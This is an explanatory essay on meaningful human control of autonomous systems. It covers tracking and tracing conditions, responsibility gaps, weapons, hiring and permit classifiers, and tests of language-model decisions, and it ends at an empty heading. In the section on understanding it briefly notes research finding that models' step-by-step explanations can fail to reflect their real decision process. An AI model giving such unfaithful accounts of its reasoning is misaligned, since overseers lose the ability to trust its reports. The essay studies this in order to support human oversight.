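# Tracking and tracing: conditions of meaningful human control beyond weapons systems

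## What is meaningful human control, and where does the idea come from?

Meaningful human control is the kind of human control over a system that leaves people morally responsible for what the system does. Having a person present is not enough, even if that person operates the system. The phrase entered international politics in 2013, in the debate on autonomous weapons, and for some years diplomats used it without agreeing on what it required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), two philosophers at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, made one of the leading attempts to define it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They proposed two conditions, called tracking and tracing, and expected both to apply well beyond war.

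### Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap

Once launched, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Some weapons already in service come close. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a briefing for diplomats from a British campaign group, describes shells that scan an area for, say, the heat of a combat vehicle's engine and strike the first object that matches. A commander chooses the area shortly before launch and has no further say in what the shell hits. The shell could hit a tractor or a school bus instead, because their engines are also warm.

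Many critics of such weapons doubt that robots of the near future can draw the distinctions that the laws of war require, above all between combatants and civilians. Others, including the Holy See, object that no machine should have power over human life and death, however well it performs. Critics also worry that if such a weapon kills the wrong people, it may be hard or even impossible to hold anyone responsible.

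Philosophers call this last problem the responsibility gap, a term that goes back to a 2004 article by Andreas Matthias on machines that learn. A responsibility gap exists when a system causes harm and no human meets the conditions for being responsible for it. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, illustrate how one could arise with a weapon that complies with the laws of war when it works properly, but one day malfunctions and strikes the wrong target. People designed, tested, built and deployed the weapon, but none of them chose that target. They also cite a real case, the American Patriot air defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft early in the 2003 Iraq war and killed the pilots.

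Legislation can close the gap for compensation by naming somebody who must answer for the weapon, since strict liability requires little more than a causal link between that person and the damage. Criminal guilt usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that convicting a commander who lacked these would be both unfair and difficult. On their view, the law cannot assign criminal responsibility to a person who never had the corresponding control, so that control must exist before anything goes wrong.

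### A phrase without a definition

The group Article 36, named after the treaty provision that obliges states to review the legality of new weapons, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in April 2013. It was responding to confusion in British policy. A minister had promised parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". But in a 2011 doctrine note, the Ministry of Defence had described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors as only a small technical step, and considered this legal as long as the controlling system properly assessed the relevant legal principles. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) pointed out that a human always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission. A promise of "human control" without a qualifier such as "meaningful" therefore rules out very little.

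The group asked instead for meaningful human control over individual attacks. Operators and planners would need adequate information about the target, the surroundings and the likely effects. A human would have to start each attack by a positive action, and the people who assessed the information and carried out the attack would be accountable for the result.

The information requirement comes from a case that recurs throughout this literature. A person sits in a room and has the job of pressing a button whenever a light goes on, and each press fires a weapon. This person is literally "in the loop", since no shot occurs without them. But they don't know what the light stands for, so nothing about the target can affect what they do, and they press the button whether it is a tank or a school bus. A wire running from the light to the trigger would fire exactly the same shots.

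Relying on machines does not in itself rule out human control. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range depends entirely on sensors and computers, and a computer then guides the missile. Horowitz and Scharre still consider the pilot in control, because the pilot combines the readings with knowledge of the weapon, the possible targets and the wider situation, and judges whether the attack is lawful. Information may not be enough for control, however. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that a person can make a real causal contribution and still lack control if they are psychologically unable to respond well under the circumstances or do not understand what the system can do.

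States quickly took up the phrase "meaningful human control". It emerged as a major theme in May 2014, when the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, held their first talks on autonomous weapons. Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024) give three reasons for its appeal in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*. A demand for control, unlike a demand for a ban, left room for some autonomous functions in weapons. People without technical training could understand it. It also let states avoid an old and intractable dispute about where automation ends and autonomy begins. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) speak of a "constructive ambiguity" that made dialogue easier. Such ambiguity is useful because the convention works by consensus, so a single objection can block a text.

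The vagueness was also deliberate. Article 36 (2016) explained that "meaningful" stands for a threshold that states have yet to negotiate, and that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would have been just as vague until someone specified the control required. The group argued from only two premises: that it is broadly unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and that a person who presses a fire button without "cognitive clarity or awareness" does not provide that control.

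Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a clear definition, "meaningful human control" risked becoming "a pleasant-sounding catchphrase". They found that some supporters saw it as a way to ensure that weapons comply with the existing laws of war, while others wanted a new legal requirement, so that a weapon could comply with every existing law and still be illegal. People also disagreed about how much an operator must know. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an association of experts critical of autonomous weapons, asked that commanders have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area. Horowitz and Scharre replied that people have been fighting without such perfect awareness since at least the invention of the catapult.

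In November 2026 the parties to the convention agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They have also not settled what "meaningful human control" means. In *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, Holland Michel (2026) reports that some think it requires a hand directly on the trigger, while others think an engineer who coded part of the targeting years earlier may already exercise some of the control.

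### Guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven drew their definition from the much older debate about free will. Philosophers have long asked what sort of control over an action makes a person responsible for it, given that every action has causes. Compatibilists answer that a person can be responsible without a special power to escape the causal order. Their view is that responsibility depends on the kind of causal process that led to the action.

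That makes compatibilism a natural place to look for an account of control over machines. If responsibility depended on a power that only humans have and that stands outside ordinary causation, handing a decision to a machine might by itself end human responsibility. If nobody were ever responsible for anything, as free will sceptics hold, there would be no responsibility to preserve. A compatibilist can ask which arrangements of people and machines preserve responsibility and which destroy it. The two Delft philosophers take one influential compatibilist theory as a promising starting point, without claiming to have settled the free will debate.

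John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza set out the theory of guidance control in their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*. They hold that a person is responsible for an act only if they have guidance control over it, which means that the process behind the act responds to reasons and is the person's own.

Agoraphobia, the fear of open or public places, illustrates how a process can fail to respond to reasons. A man with severe agoraphobia sees from his window that somebody in the street needs help. He recognises that he ought to help, and could do so at no serious risk, but he stays indoors. His behaviour comes from his own mind, but others may excuse him because the phobia makes it extremely difficult for him to act on the reason he acknowledges. Fischer and Ravizza require a process that leads a person to recognise strong reasons and act on them across a sufficiently broad range of circumstances,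 though not to respond to every good reason on every occasion. To test this, one asks what the same process would have produced had the reasons been different. The person need not have been able to bring those other circumstances about, because the test is only meant to show how the actual process is disposed to work.

The other half of the theory concerns ownership. Suppose someone settles an important matter by tossing a coin. She has no influence over how it lands, but she knows the method is random and chooses to rely on it, so she has to accept that others will hold her to the outcome. In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, she has taken responsibility for the process, which means she sees that her decisions affect the world and that other people may respond to her morally because of them, and she has proper evidence for both beliefs. In a victim of brainwashing, somebody else put in place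 the process that now produces his decisions. He therefore has grounds for not regarding it as his own, even though it may respond well to reasons.

### The machine as part of the process

Fischer and Ravizza mainly had in mind processes inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend their account to processes that include things outside it. They draw on work in the philosophy of mind, such as that of Andy Clark and David Chalmers, which holds that thinking can include notebooks, instruments and other parts of a person's surroundings. An autonomous weapon can then count as part of the process through which people decide and act. One can ask whether the whole process, including the weapon, responds to reasons and belongs to somebody, as Fischer and Ravizza ask of a mind.

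The argument probably needs less philosophy of mind than this. Whether or not a mind can literally extend into a missile, people do act by means of missiles, just as the woman in the example acts by means of her coin. The harder problem is that a coin toss has one owner, while a weapon has programmers, manufacturers, commanders and operators behind it, each of whom may understand only part of what it does. An idea of ownership that fits a single mind cannot be applied unchanged to such a group, and much of the 2018 account is an attempt to say what should replace it.

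In this account, "system" means the whole sociotechnical system, which is the technology together with the people, rules and institutions through which it works. It includes an operator's training, the design of the screen and the law that determines who is accountable for what. Two armies could therefore use the same drone, and only one of them might have it under meaningful human control.

This boundary bears on a dispute about the stage at which humans must exercise control. Peter Asaro, a philosopher and prominent critic of autonomous weapons, has insisted that a human must decide on each attack close to the moment it happens. Mark Roorda has argued that commanders who properly follow NATO's targeting procedures before deployment can retain enough control even if no human takes part in the attack itself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control can work at a distance,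 through plans and procedures, but he seems to assume that present procedures will suffice for any future weapon, and they disagree. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* likewise treats control as shared among developers, commanders and operators. It suggests that operators, whom public debate tends to treat as the last safeguard, in some ways have the least control.

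### The two conditions and their reach

The resulting account has two conditions, one for each half of guidance control. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, and to respond differently if those reasons or the facts were different. The tracing condition requires a system's actions to be traceable to at least one human who can understand both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold that person responsible for what it does.

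Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present tracking and tracing as necessary conditions, so a system that fails either one is not under meaningful human control. Meeting both does not make a system good, because people can fully control a machine and use it for bad ends. They are then to blame for what it does.

Neither condition mentions weapons, and this is intentional. The 2018 paper says its ideas "apply equally to automated decision-making" by machine learning systems. Its reason is that control and accountability matter wherever basic rights are at stake, including freedom and privacy as well as life and physical integrity. Traffic accidents, medical practice and the abuse of personal data can affect people's lives as much as military operations do. Part of the account also has a civilian origin. The idea that users must check in advance whether a system will let them do what they ought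 to do comes from van den Hoven's 1998 chapter on moral responsibility and information technology in public office.

Still, the paper gives automated decision-making only that one sentence, and it develops only one civilian case, the self-driving car. Wider applications came later. The research handbook that Abbink and colleagues introduce covers four fields: automated mobility, medicine and care, the military, and recommender and decision-support systems. These last systems rank or recommend options, such as job applicants in recruitment software, while a human formally decides. Other researchers have applied the two conditions to public agencies.

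## What does it take for a system to track human reasons?

Fischer and Ravizza ask whether the process behind an act would respond to reasons across a broad enough range of circumstances. Applying this test to a machine requires a definition of "respond". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took theirs from the theory of knowledge, where the American philosopher Robert Nozick had asked a similar question about how closely a belief must depend on the facts to count as knowledge. He called the right kind of dependence "tracking".

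### Nozick's conditions for knowledge

Philosophers long defined knowledge as true belief with a good justification. In 1963 Edmund Gettier described cases that meet this definition but do not seem to be knowledge. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give a tennis version. A viewer sees that Federer is close to beating Nadal in the Wimbledon final and goes to get coffee. She comes back to see Federer serving at match point and turns off the television, sure that he is the champion. But while she was away, rain had stopped play and the BBC had started showing the previous year's final, which Federer also won. Play resumes later and Federer does win. Her belief is true and she had good grounds for it, but it came from a recording of a different match.

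Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, an abridged text from his 1981 book *Philosophical Explanations*, replaces justification with two conditionals. Let P be a statement and B(P) mean that a certain person believes it. The sign ¬ means "not", and □→ stands for "if this were so, that would be so". The person knows that P when all four of these hold:

1. P is true: P
2. The person believes it: B(P)
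3. If P were not true, the person would not believe it: ¬P □→ ¬B(P)
4. If P were true, the person would believe it: P □→ B(P)

The tennis viewer fails at line 3. Had Federer lost after the rain, she would still believe that he had won.

Line 4 can seem redundant, since P is true and the person already believes it. Nozick defends it with a case from Gilbert Harman. Somebody kills a dictator, the newspapers report it, and then all the country's media falsely deny it. Everyone who sees the denial either believes it or no longer knows what to think. One person happens to miss it and goes on believing the truth. He is right only by luck, because he would have given up his true belief if he had read a later edition.

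These conditionals concern, roughly, only the situations closest to the actual one. Nozick discusses a man named Henry who drives through the countryside, sees a barn in good light and believes it is a barn. Normally he knows that it is one. But if the district is full of papier-mâché imitations, he does not know this even when he is looking at a real barn, because an imitation might easily have stood in its place and would have fooled him. Imitations in some other country make no difference. Henry's eyesight is equally good whether or not there are imitations nearby, so whether he tracks the truth depends partly on where he is.

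Nozick also had to add that the method of forming the belief stays the same. A grandmother sees that her grandson is well. If he were ill, the family would keep him away and tell her he was fine, so she would believe he was well either way. She still knows he is well, because she can see him. Her knowledge depends on what she would believe if he were ill and she still judged by looking at him.

### From a believer to a system

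Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven put a machine in the place of the method. In their example a military agent relies on a system, M, to find out whether children are present at a target. Let P mean that children are present, and U that the agent uses M to find out:

- If children were absent and the agent used M, M would not indicate children: (¬P ∧ U) □→ ¬M(P)
- If children were present and the agent used M, M would indicate them: (P ∧ U) □→ M(P)

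Because M stays fixed, the result holds for one system in one configuration. A software update may produce a different M, and the system's users then have to test again.

A weapon could meet both conditionals and fire regardless of what its sensors indicate. The 2018 account therefore requires double tracking. The system must follow the morally relevant facts, and it must also follow the reasons of the people behind it and put them into effect. The two philosophers state this other half in words, but it fits the same notation. Let R mean that the relevant human reasons favour some action X:

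- If the reasons favoured X, the system would do X: R □→ X
- If the reasons did not favour X, the system would not do X: ¬R □→ ¬X

In the paper's illustration, the people at the target turn out to be young men carrying explosives, who could in principle be a legitimate target. This changes the agent's reasons, and the system's behaviour has to change with them. Reasons can also change while the facts at the target stay the same, such as when a government agrees to a ceasefire. A drone that recognises every child but cannot take in the ceasefire order does not track human reasons, even though it responds to the facts at the target.

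According to Kozlovski's *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025), a system that tracks human reasons must identify the relevant reasons, weigh them against one another and act on the result. A hiring system that considers only an applicant's experience responds to a relevant reason, but it fails this condition because it ignores everything else that bears on whether she suits the job. Whose reasons the system should track is a separate dispute.

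Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explicitly do not require a system to have a general capacity for moral understanding in order to track human reasons. They compare tracking to the way the mercury in a thermometer follows the temperature of a room. They also hold that tracking depends partly on what the users know. Suppose a cockpit gauge always shows 10% more fuel than the tank holds. The gauge tracks the fuel for a crew who know about the error, but not for a new crew who haven't been told.

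Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's condition is stricter than Nozick's in one respect. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *philosophical explanations* classes Nozick's theory as externalist, meaning that a person can know something because a reliable process produced the belief, even if they cannot show that the process is reliable. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to be responsive "demonstrably and verifiably". A machine that tracked human reasons by luck, and that nobody could test, would not meet their condition.

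### The wolf and the husky

The main example of failure is a classifier that learns to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It labels new pictures correctly, but it relies on the background. Most of the wolves it learned from stood in snow and the huskies did not, so it labels anything in snow a wolf. To track the animals, it would have to label both correctly in "a great variety" of settings, including snow and green vegetation. It fails on both, since it would label a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf on grass a husky. Requiring a great variety of settings goes further than Nozick's condition, which covers only situations close to the actual one, and is nearer to Fischer and Ravizza's broad range of circumstances.

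The example comes from an experiment by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. They deliberately trained a bad classifier, which the retelling makes sound better than it was. They used 20 pictures, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had some training in machine learning. The classifier mislabeled a husky in snow and a wolf without snow, but 10 of the students still trusted it to work well in the real world. Only 3 trusted it after they also saw which parts of each picture had produced the label.

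Another experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues is better evidence that high accuracy can hide a failure to track. They trained two classifiers to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism in an old collection of online discussions. One learned from the full text, and the other from text stripped of many features that would be useless elsewhere, such as header information and the names of frequent authors. On messages held back from the same collection, the full-text classifier was more accurate (94.0% against 88.6%), so anyone choosing by that test would have picked it. But on web pages about the two subjects, it was much less accurate than the other (57.3% against 69.0%).

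The logic of conditionals explains why a good record is not enough. In elementary logic, an "if–then" statement is false only when the "if" part is true and the "then" part is false. So if a record contains no husky in snow, the statement "if the picture shows a husky in snow, the classifier labels it a husky" counts as true of that record. Nozick's "would" conditionals are harder to satisfy because they concern what would happen if such a picture arrived, and a record without such pictures provides no evidence about that. A larger record helps only if it contains the missing combinations.

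### The Exocet

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also discuss a case from the Falklands War of 1982. On their account, the British navy's Goalkeeper system classified an incoming Exocet missile as friendly because the Exocet was a French weapon of a kind that allies used, although Argentina had launched this one. The system failed both halves of double tracking because it tracked the type of missile and not which side had fired it. That factual error also kept it from serving the commanders' reason, which was to stop enemy missiles rather than missiles with certain material features.

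The story is historically doubtful. The two philosophers name no ship, but a similar allegation concerned HMS Sheffield, a destroyer hit by an Exocet in May 1982. In Hansard (1983), the record of the British parliament, a defence minister replied that the ship's computers "functioned effectively" and that the claim of mistaken identity was "without foundation". A ministry has obvious motives for such a denial. But the navy's board of inquiry, which was severe about much else, blamed the ship's failure to act on a warning from HMS Glasgow. It also noted that the Sheffield had no close-in defence system, the category Goalkeeper belongs to.

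The case still works as a hypothetical. The real events arguably include a tracking failure too, if the whole ship counts as the system. Another ship had detected the attacking aircraft and broadcast the agreed codeword, but the Sheffield's officers neither called the crew to action stations nor fired decoys.

### How reliable is reliable enough?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people may have to set a "reasonable threshold" for how reliably a system must respond before it counts as tracking for a particular purpose. Read strictly, the conditionals would disqualify almost every system, because any detector sometimes misses a child or reports one who is not there, and machine-learning systems typically work with probabilities.

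One way to write this is to replace "would" with "would, with at least a certain probability":

- Pr(M indicates children, if children are present) ≥ t₁
- Pr(M indicates no children, if none are present) ≥ t₂

The probabilities must cover the circumstances in which people will use the system, not only those in which they tested it. There are two thresholds because there are two kinds of error, and with a given detector a designer can usually reduce one only by accepting more of the other. An army that fears killing children more than it fears calling off attacks unnecessarily will set t₁ very high and accept a lower t₂.

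These numbers have to be chosen, because no technical fact determines them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make the required level depend on the context. A robot in health care, for example, should respond more readily to a person's signs of distress than a robot in a shop. They do not say who should set the level, and Calvert (2025), a transport researcher at Delft, finds that the concept still lacks sufficiently explicit guidelines for applying it. This is a serious weakness, because a manufacturer allowed to choose the threshold can set it low enough to bring nearly any product under "meaningful human control". The threshold should also apply to each important reason separately rather than to an average, because a car that responds correctly to 99% of road users might still fail to respond to almost every wheelchair user.

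### Changing the surroundings

Henry could come to know about barns without better eyesight if somebody removed the imitations. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the same idea to engineering. An automated car that cannot deal safely with pedestrians and cyclists may still be under meaningful human control if it drives in separate lanes where it never meets them. The car is no better at handling cyclists, but meeting one is now a remote possibility, and the system only has to respond correctly to what may plausibly happen.

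Limiting the situations a system faces is a legitimate way to secure tracking, and it often costs less than improving the machine. But control then depends on the barrier. If a fence that keeps cyclists out of an automated car's lane falls down, the car loses its tracking at once, even though its accident statistics haven't changed. The method suits some fields much better than others. A road authority can keep most cyclists out of a lane, but on a battlefield the enemy has a strong incentive to create situations that a weapon handles badly. A public office could let software decide only routine applications and send the rest to officials, but it would need a reliable way to tell which applications are routine, and that sorting would also have to track the relevant facts.

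### A permit classifier

The numbers in this example are invented. A city licenses café tables on the pavement. The rules require the tables to leave enough room for a wheelchair to pass. They attach no importance to which firm drew the site plan. The city trains a classifier on old decisions and compares it with its officials on 1,000 past applications:

| Test | Decisions that should change | Decisions that changed |
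|---|---|---|
| 1,000 past applications, unaltered | – | – (950 agree with the officials) |
| 100 applications, width of the free pavement altered | 100 | 40 |
| 100 other applications, name of the drawing firm altered | 0 | 30 |

To test pavement width, the city picks applications that are otherwise in order, so that only the width should determine the outcome. In 60 of the 100, the classifier still gives the answer that was right for the old width. If the 100 are a representative sample of such applications, the true rate of correct changes is probably between about 31% and 50%, far below any threshold a city could defend.

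A classifier could produce these results and still agree with the officials 95% of the time. Perhaps experienced firms nearly always leave enough room, so the firm's name predicted the officials' decisions almost as well as the width did. The classifier could then have relied on the name, as the classifier in the earlier example relied on snow. And if the officials had approved 950 of the 1,000 applications, a system that approved every application would also agree with them 95% of the time. That system would even pass the test with the firm's name, because it never changes its decision, so the city needs both tests.

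Some systems give different answers when they process the same file twice, but this randomness alone is unlikely to explain the 30 wrong changes. If the system agrees with the officials in 95% of cases, two independent runs can differ on at most about 9.5% of files on average (2 × 0.05 × 0.95). To check, the city should run unaltered files repeatedly and count how often the decision changes. Language models can vary a lot in borderline cases. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) describes 65 requests that a DeepSeek model had each approved in between 25% and 75% of four runs. In 34 further runs per request, only 24 of the 65 stayed within that range, so four runs are too few to show reliably how much a decision varies.

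So the classifier does not track pavement width, at least among applications like these, and something irrelevant affects its decisions. The example covers only two facts out of perhaps dozens, and it has no figures for the officials. They might also overlook a narrow pavement or favour a familiar firm, and the classifier may have learned to do so from them. Some altered files may describe combinations that hardly ever occur, which would matter less on Nozick's view than on the 2018 one. An official who measures the pavement before signing could correct the classifier's mistakes, so the office as a whole might track the width even though its software does not.

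### Tests of real models

Researchers have begun to test language models in this way, and some of the results are no better than the invented ones. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines AI judges, language models that grade other models' answers. The researchers took 500 conversations about health, each with one grading criterion, and for each had a model write one answer that met the criterion and one that violated it. The judge should have reversed its verdict in every pair, but it did so in 37.7% of them. Some of the shortfall may be due to the answers, since a fairly small model wrote them.

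In law, *Which Changes Matter?* (2026) uses the same pair of tests as the permit example. The outcome should change when an edit alters a legally material fact, but not when it alters the defendant's demographic details, the writing style or expert opinions on irrelevant points. Existing models were vulnerable to misleading references to statutes that did not apply. A system that turns legal requirements into explicit constraints did better.

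Some models are less affected by irrelevant details. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) includes an attribute that should not matter in control versions of a set of decisions about drugs. A statistical reconstruction of the model's choices identified that attribute as the deciding one in only about 1.1% to 1.6% of cases. The researchers also asked the model what had decided its choice. Where its answer differed from the reconstruction, they removed or neutralised the evidence for each attribute in turn. The attribute identified by the reconstruction more often had the greater effect. A model's own account of its reasons is therefore weak evidence of tracking, and altering the facts is a better test.

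All these tests change the facts but not the policy, so they cover only half of double tracking. To test the other half, the city would have to change its rule, say from 1.5 to 2 metres of free pavement, and check whether the decisions change to match. A classifier trained on old decisions will keep applying the old rule until somebody retrains it. A language model that reads the current criteria with each application could adapt the same day, unless past decisions in its instructions influence it to keep following the old practice. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* describes a way to measure that influence by showing the model the same past cases marked as all approved, all denied or without any outcome, and comparing its decisions.

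## What does it take to trace an outcome to a responsible human?

A system could pass every test of this kind and still have nobody behind it who understands it or accepts responsibility for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven added the tracing condition to rule this out. They start from an old example in which a man gets drunk, drives and causes a serious accident. By then he is in no state to respond to reasons, which would normally excuse him. But he was sober when he started drinking, and he knew that he was going to drive and how that could end. So his responsibility for the accident traces back to his decision to drink. Nearly all sides in the free will debate accept some version of this reasoning.

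Responsibility can also trace back to someone other than the driver, such as a person who secretly drugged his tea or tampered with his brakes. But most philosophers who write about tracing have in mind one individual at two different times. A complex machine has designers, manufacturers, trainers and operators, and software that selects its own actions contributes to the harm.

### Two kinds of understanding in one person

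To meet the tracing condition, a system needs at least one human, somewhere in its design or use, of whom both of these are true:

- They understand, or are in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
- They understand, or are in a position to understand, that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects, given the role they occupy.

It has to be the same person. Somebody who knows a system's weaknesses but thinks its use is other people's business has no motive to act on that knowledge. Somebody who accepts responsibility but misjudges the system doesn't know when to act. The 2018 paper describes a weapon whose makers and users divide the two kinds of understanding between them:

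| | Understand the weapon's limits? | Accept responsibility for its use? |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers | Yes | No, they assume that the commanders will make the moral decisions |
| Commanders | No, they overrate the weapon because they lack training or experience | Yes |

Neither row has a "yes" in both columns, though each column has one. Nobody in this example intends any misuse, and the people who built the weapon know its flaws. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven still conclude that the weapon is outside meaningful human control and that there is arguably a responsibility gap.

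An army could fix this by training its commanders properly, or by making the programmers share responsibility for how others use the weapon. A regulation that simply declares the commanders responsible would not be enough, because it would not ensure that they have the knowledge they need. Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal, has listed what a general would need to consider before deploying such a weapon, including whether it can comply with the law in that particular battlespace, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and whether the staff could switch it off at once. There is also some evidence that people who rely on computers for their decisions come to feel less responsible for the results.

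The phrase "in a position to understand" is a problem here, because the programmers could surely see, if they thought about it for a minute, that others might blame them. On a generous reading, they would meet both requirements and the example would contain no gap. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven clearly do not intend this, because they want people along the chain to be "capable and motivated" to prevent harm. So for acceptance of responsibility, the condition should require people to actually be aware that others might blame them, which is stricter than its wording.

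### The duty to check beforehand

In the 1990s, Van den Hoven studied the related problem of people who work through computer systems they did not design. He argued that they have a meta-task responsibility, a duty to make sure that the conditions exist for them to do the task responsibly.

Modern airliners carry a collision avoidance system that steers the plane to safety and coordinates with nearby aircraft. In a split-second emergency, pilots should normally defer to it. But they can override it, and sometimes they should, for example when the pilot of the other plane has obviously overridden theirs. Suppose a pilot tries to do this and discovers that the system does not allow it. By then the pilot may have no way to avoid a collision. But before the flight, the pilot could have checked whether the system would allow what the job might require, or asked someone else to check. A pilot who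 did neither is responsible for the collision in much the same way as the drunk driver is for his accident.

Pilots cannot inspect everything, so they have to rely on engineers, inspectors, mechanics and administrative staff. If one of these people does careless work that the pilot could not have discovered, responsibility traces to that person. Designers and producers also have a duty to build the system so that its users can carry out their checks without undue difficulty. A company that closes its commercial software to inspection to protect trade secrets may also prevent its customers from checking it. On van den Hoven's view, such a company has little ground to blame customers for not checking more carefully.

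### How much understanding is enough?

Kozlovski asks whether a person must have expert knowledge of a system's inner logic or only know how it typically behaves. The account is intentionally open on this point so that designers can adapt it to different settings. For systems that learn, whether anyone can meet the tracing condition depends on the answer.

When an ordinary machine goes wrong, people usually trace the error to its designers or owners, who control how it operates. As *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* recounts, Matthias argued that this practice fails for machines that learn from experience, because nobody programmed the particular behaviour that caused the harm. Even the developers of a deep learning model often can't explain how it reached a given result.

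The remedies that Kozlovski reviewed in 2025 all have drawbacks. Engineers can build a model that is interpretable from the start, but this takes a lot of computing power and expertise in the field. They can build a second model to interpret the first, but its explanations may be no more than plausible stories. They can also have a language model write out its reasoning step by step. Kozlovski quotes a 2025 paper by Barez and colleagues, who warn that such accounts can be convincing "while not faithfully reflecting the true decision process of the model", and that this is not rare.

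The tracing condition refers to a system's capabilities and effects, and neither term implies knowledge of its inner workings. If the condition did require that knowledge, hardly any system built on a large learned model could meet it today. One could accept that result and keep such models away from decisions that affect people's rights. But people also have limited insight into themselves. Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, call the usual focus on knowledge and control "a red herring" because evidence from cognitive science suggests that individual humans face very similar problems with both.

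However, knowing the system's typical behaviour is not enough. The students who trusted the wolf classifier had seen how it typically behaved and still misjudged it. A reasonable standard would require the person to know where the system fails and how extensively it has been tested. They can learn much of this without examining the system's inner workings, by using tests like those in the permit example.

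The limits of testing affect how far someone can accept an outcome in advance. The woman who relied on a coin toss knew the two possible results and what each would commit her to. Someone who lets a learned model act freely in untested situations may not know the range of possible outcomes. She can accept responsibility for taking the risk, but she can't take ownership of the particular result as the woman with the coin can. Restricting what the model may do, and where, brings her closer to the coin tosser's position, even if the model remains as opaque as before.

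### The manager and the hiring system

Kozlovski separates three meanings of "responsible" with an imaginary case. Herbert, a human resources executive, interviews and ranks the applicants for a job. He hires Abigail and rejects April, who complains that he turned her down because of her ethnicity. A panel investigates and finds him responsible for discrimination. The panel could mean any of three things:

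- Accountability: Herbert deserves blame, because he had enough knowledge and control.
- Answerability: Herbert is the person who can explain or justify the decision.
- Attributability: the decision reflects Herbert's own values, and so shows him to be someone who discriminates.

As long as Herbert decides alone, all three may well apply. In a 2022 paper that Kozlovski discusses, Baum and colleagues gave him a decision-support system. Because of a bias against Black women, the system advises him to exclude April, and he does. It gives no reasons for its advice, but it is accredited, so Herbert has good grounds to believe that it is free of such bias.

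Kozlovski concludes that Herbert is no longer directly responsible in any of the three senses. Herbert did not know that he was discriminating, so he does not deserve blame for it. He can explain why he followed the system but not why it advised against April, and in effect he only passes on its decision. The rejection does not express any of his values either. Herbert is like the man who presses a button whenever a light goes on, except that Herbert had good reason to trust the system.

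The hiring process may still meet the tracing condition, since the responsible person may be somebody other than Herbert. Perhaps an examiner at the accrediting body could have discovered the bias and knew that employers would rely on the certificate. In that case, the outcome can be traced to the examiner. But perhaps the examiner tested only how well the system predicted job performance, while the vendor's engineers knew about the bias and assumed that accreditation would deal with it. The hiring system would then have the same problem as the divided weapon.

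Baum and colleagues want decision-support systems to give reasons for their advice, as human experts do. That would help Herbert if the stated reasons were the real ones. Santoni de Sio, whom Kozlovski also quotes, considers explainable algorithms neither sufficient nor necessary for closing responsibility gaps, and the hiring case supports his view. The company could submit the same application several times, changing only the details that indicate ethnicity and sex, and see whether the advice changed. If it did, the company would know enough to stop using the system, even if nobody could explain how the bias arose.

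### Four responsibility gaps

If responsibility has several senses, it can fail in several ways. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias described only one of four gaps, the culpability gap, in which nobody deserves blame for a harm. In their example, an automated car is involved in a road crash that people could have avoided, although no single person could have predicted or prevented it.

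Two other gaps concern explanation. In a moral accountability gap, people cannot give one another the reasons for what they did, as when a doctor relies on an AI diagnosis and cannot explain it to the patient. In a public accountability gap, public bodies cannot explain their decisions to citizens. This can happen when the real discretion has moved from officials to software experts and data analysts, often at private companies, whose work is harder to scrutinise.

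The active responsibility gap can exist before any harm occurs. It arises when people who design or use a system do not recognise their duty to prevent it from doing harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil that duty. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a technology company manager who sincerely believes that her products benefit the public and that their effects on privacy or political freedom are not her concern. The programmers in the weapon example also fail to recognise their duty. Soldiers who know the law but have too little training, or cannot resist pressure from their superiors, lack the ability or motivation to fulfil theirs.

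Responsibility gaps can also arise without learning machines. Bureaucracies and corporations have long caused harm through many small contributions, none of which seems to deserve much blame, and political theorists call this the problem of many hands. AI adds opacity and more participants. Because the causes differ, a measure that closes one gap can leave others open. A strict liability law may compensate a crash victim without making any engineer more careful about the next design. An explanation tool may help the doctor without changing how the manager understands her job.

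Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think all four gaps matter. They worry about the culpability gap because people who can legitimately escape blame have less incentive to prevent harm. Victims are also less likely to receive compensation, and the public may look for a scapegoat.

### Do responsibility gaps exist?

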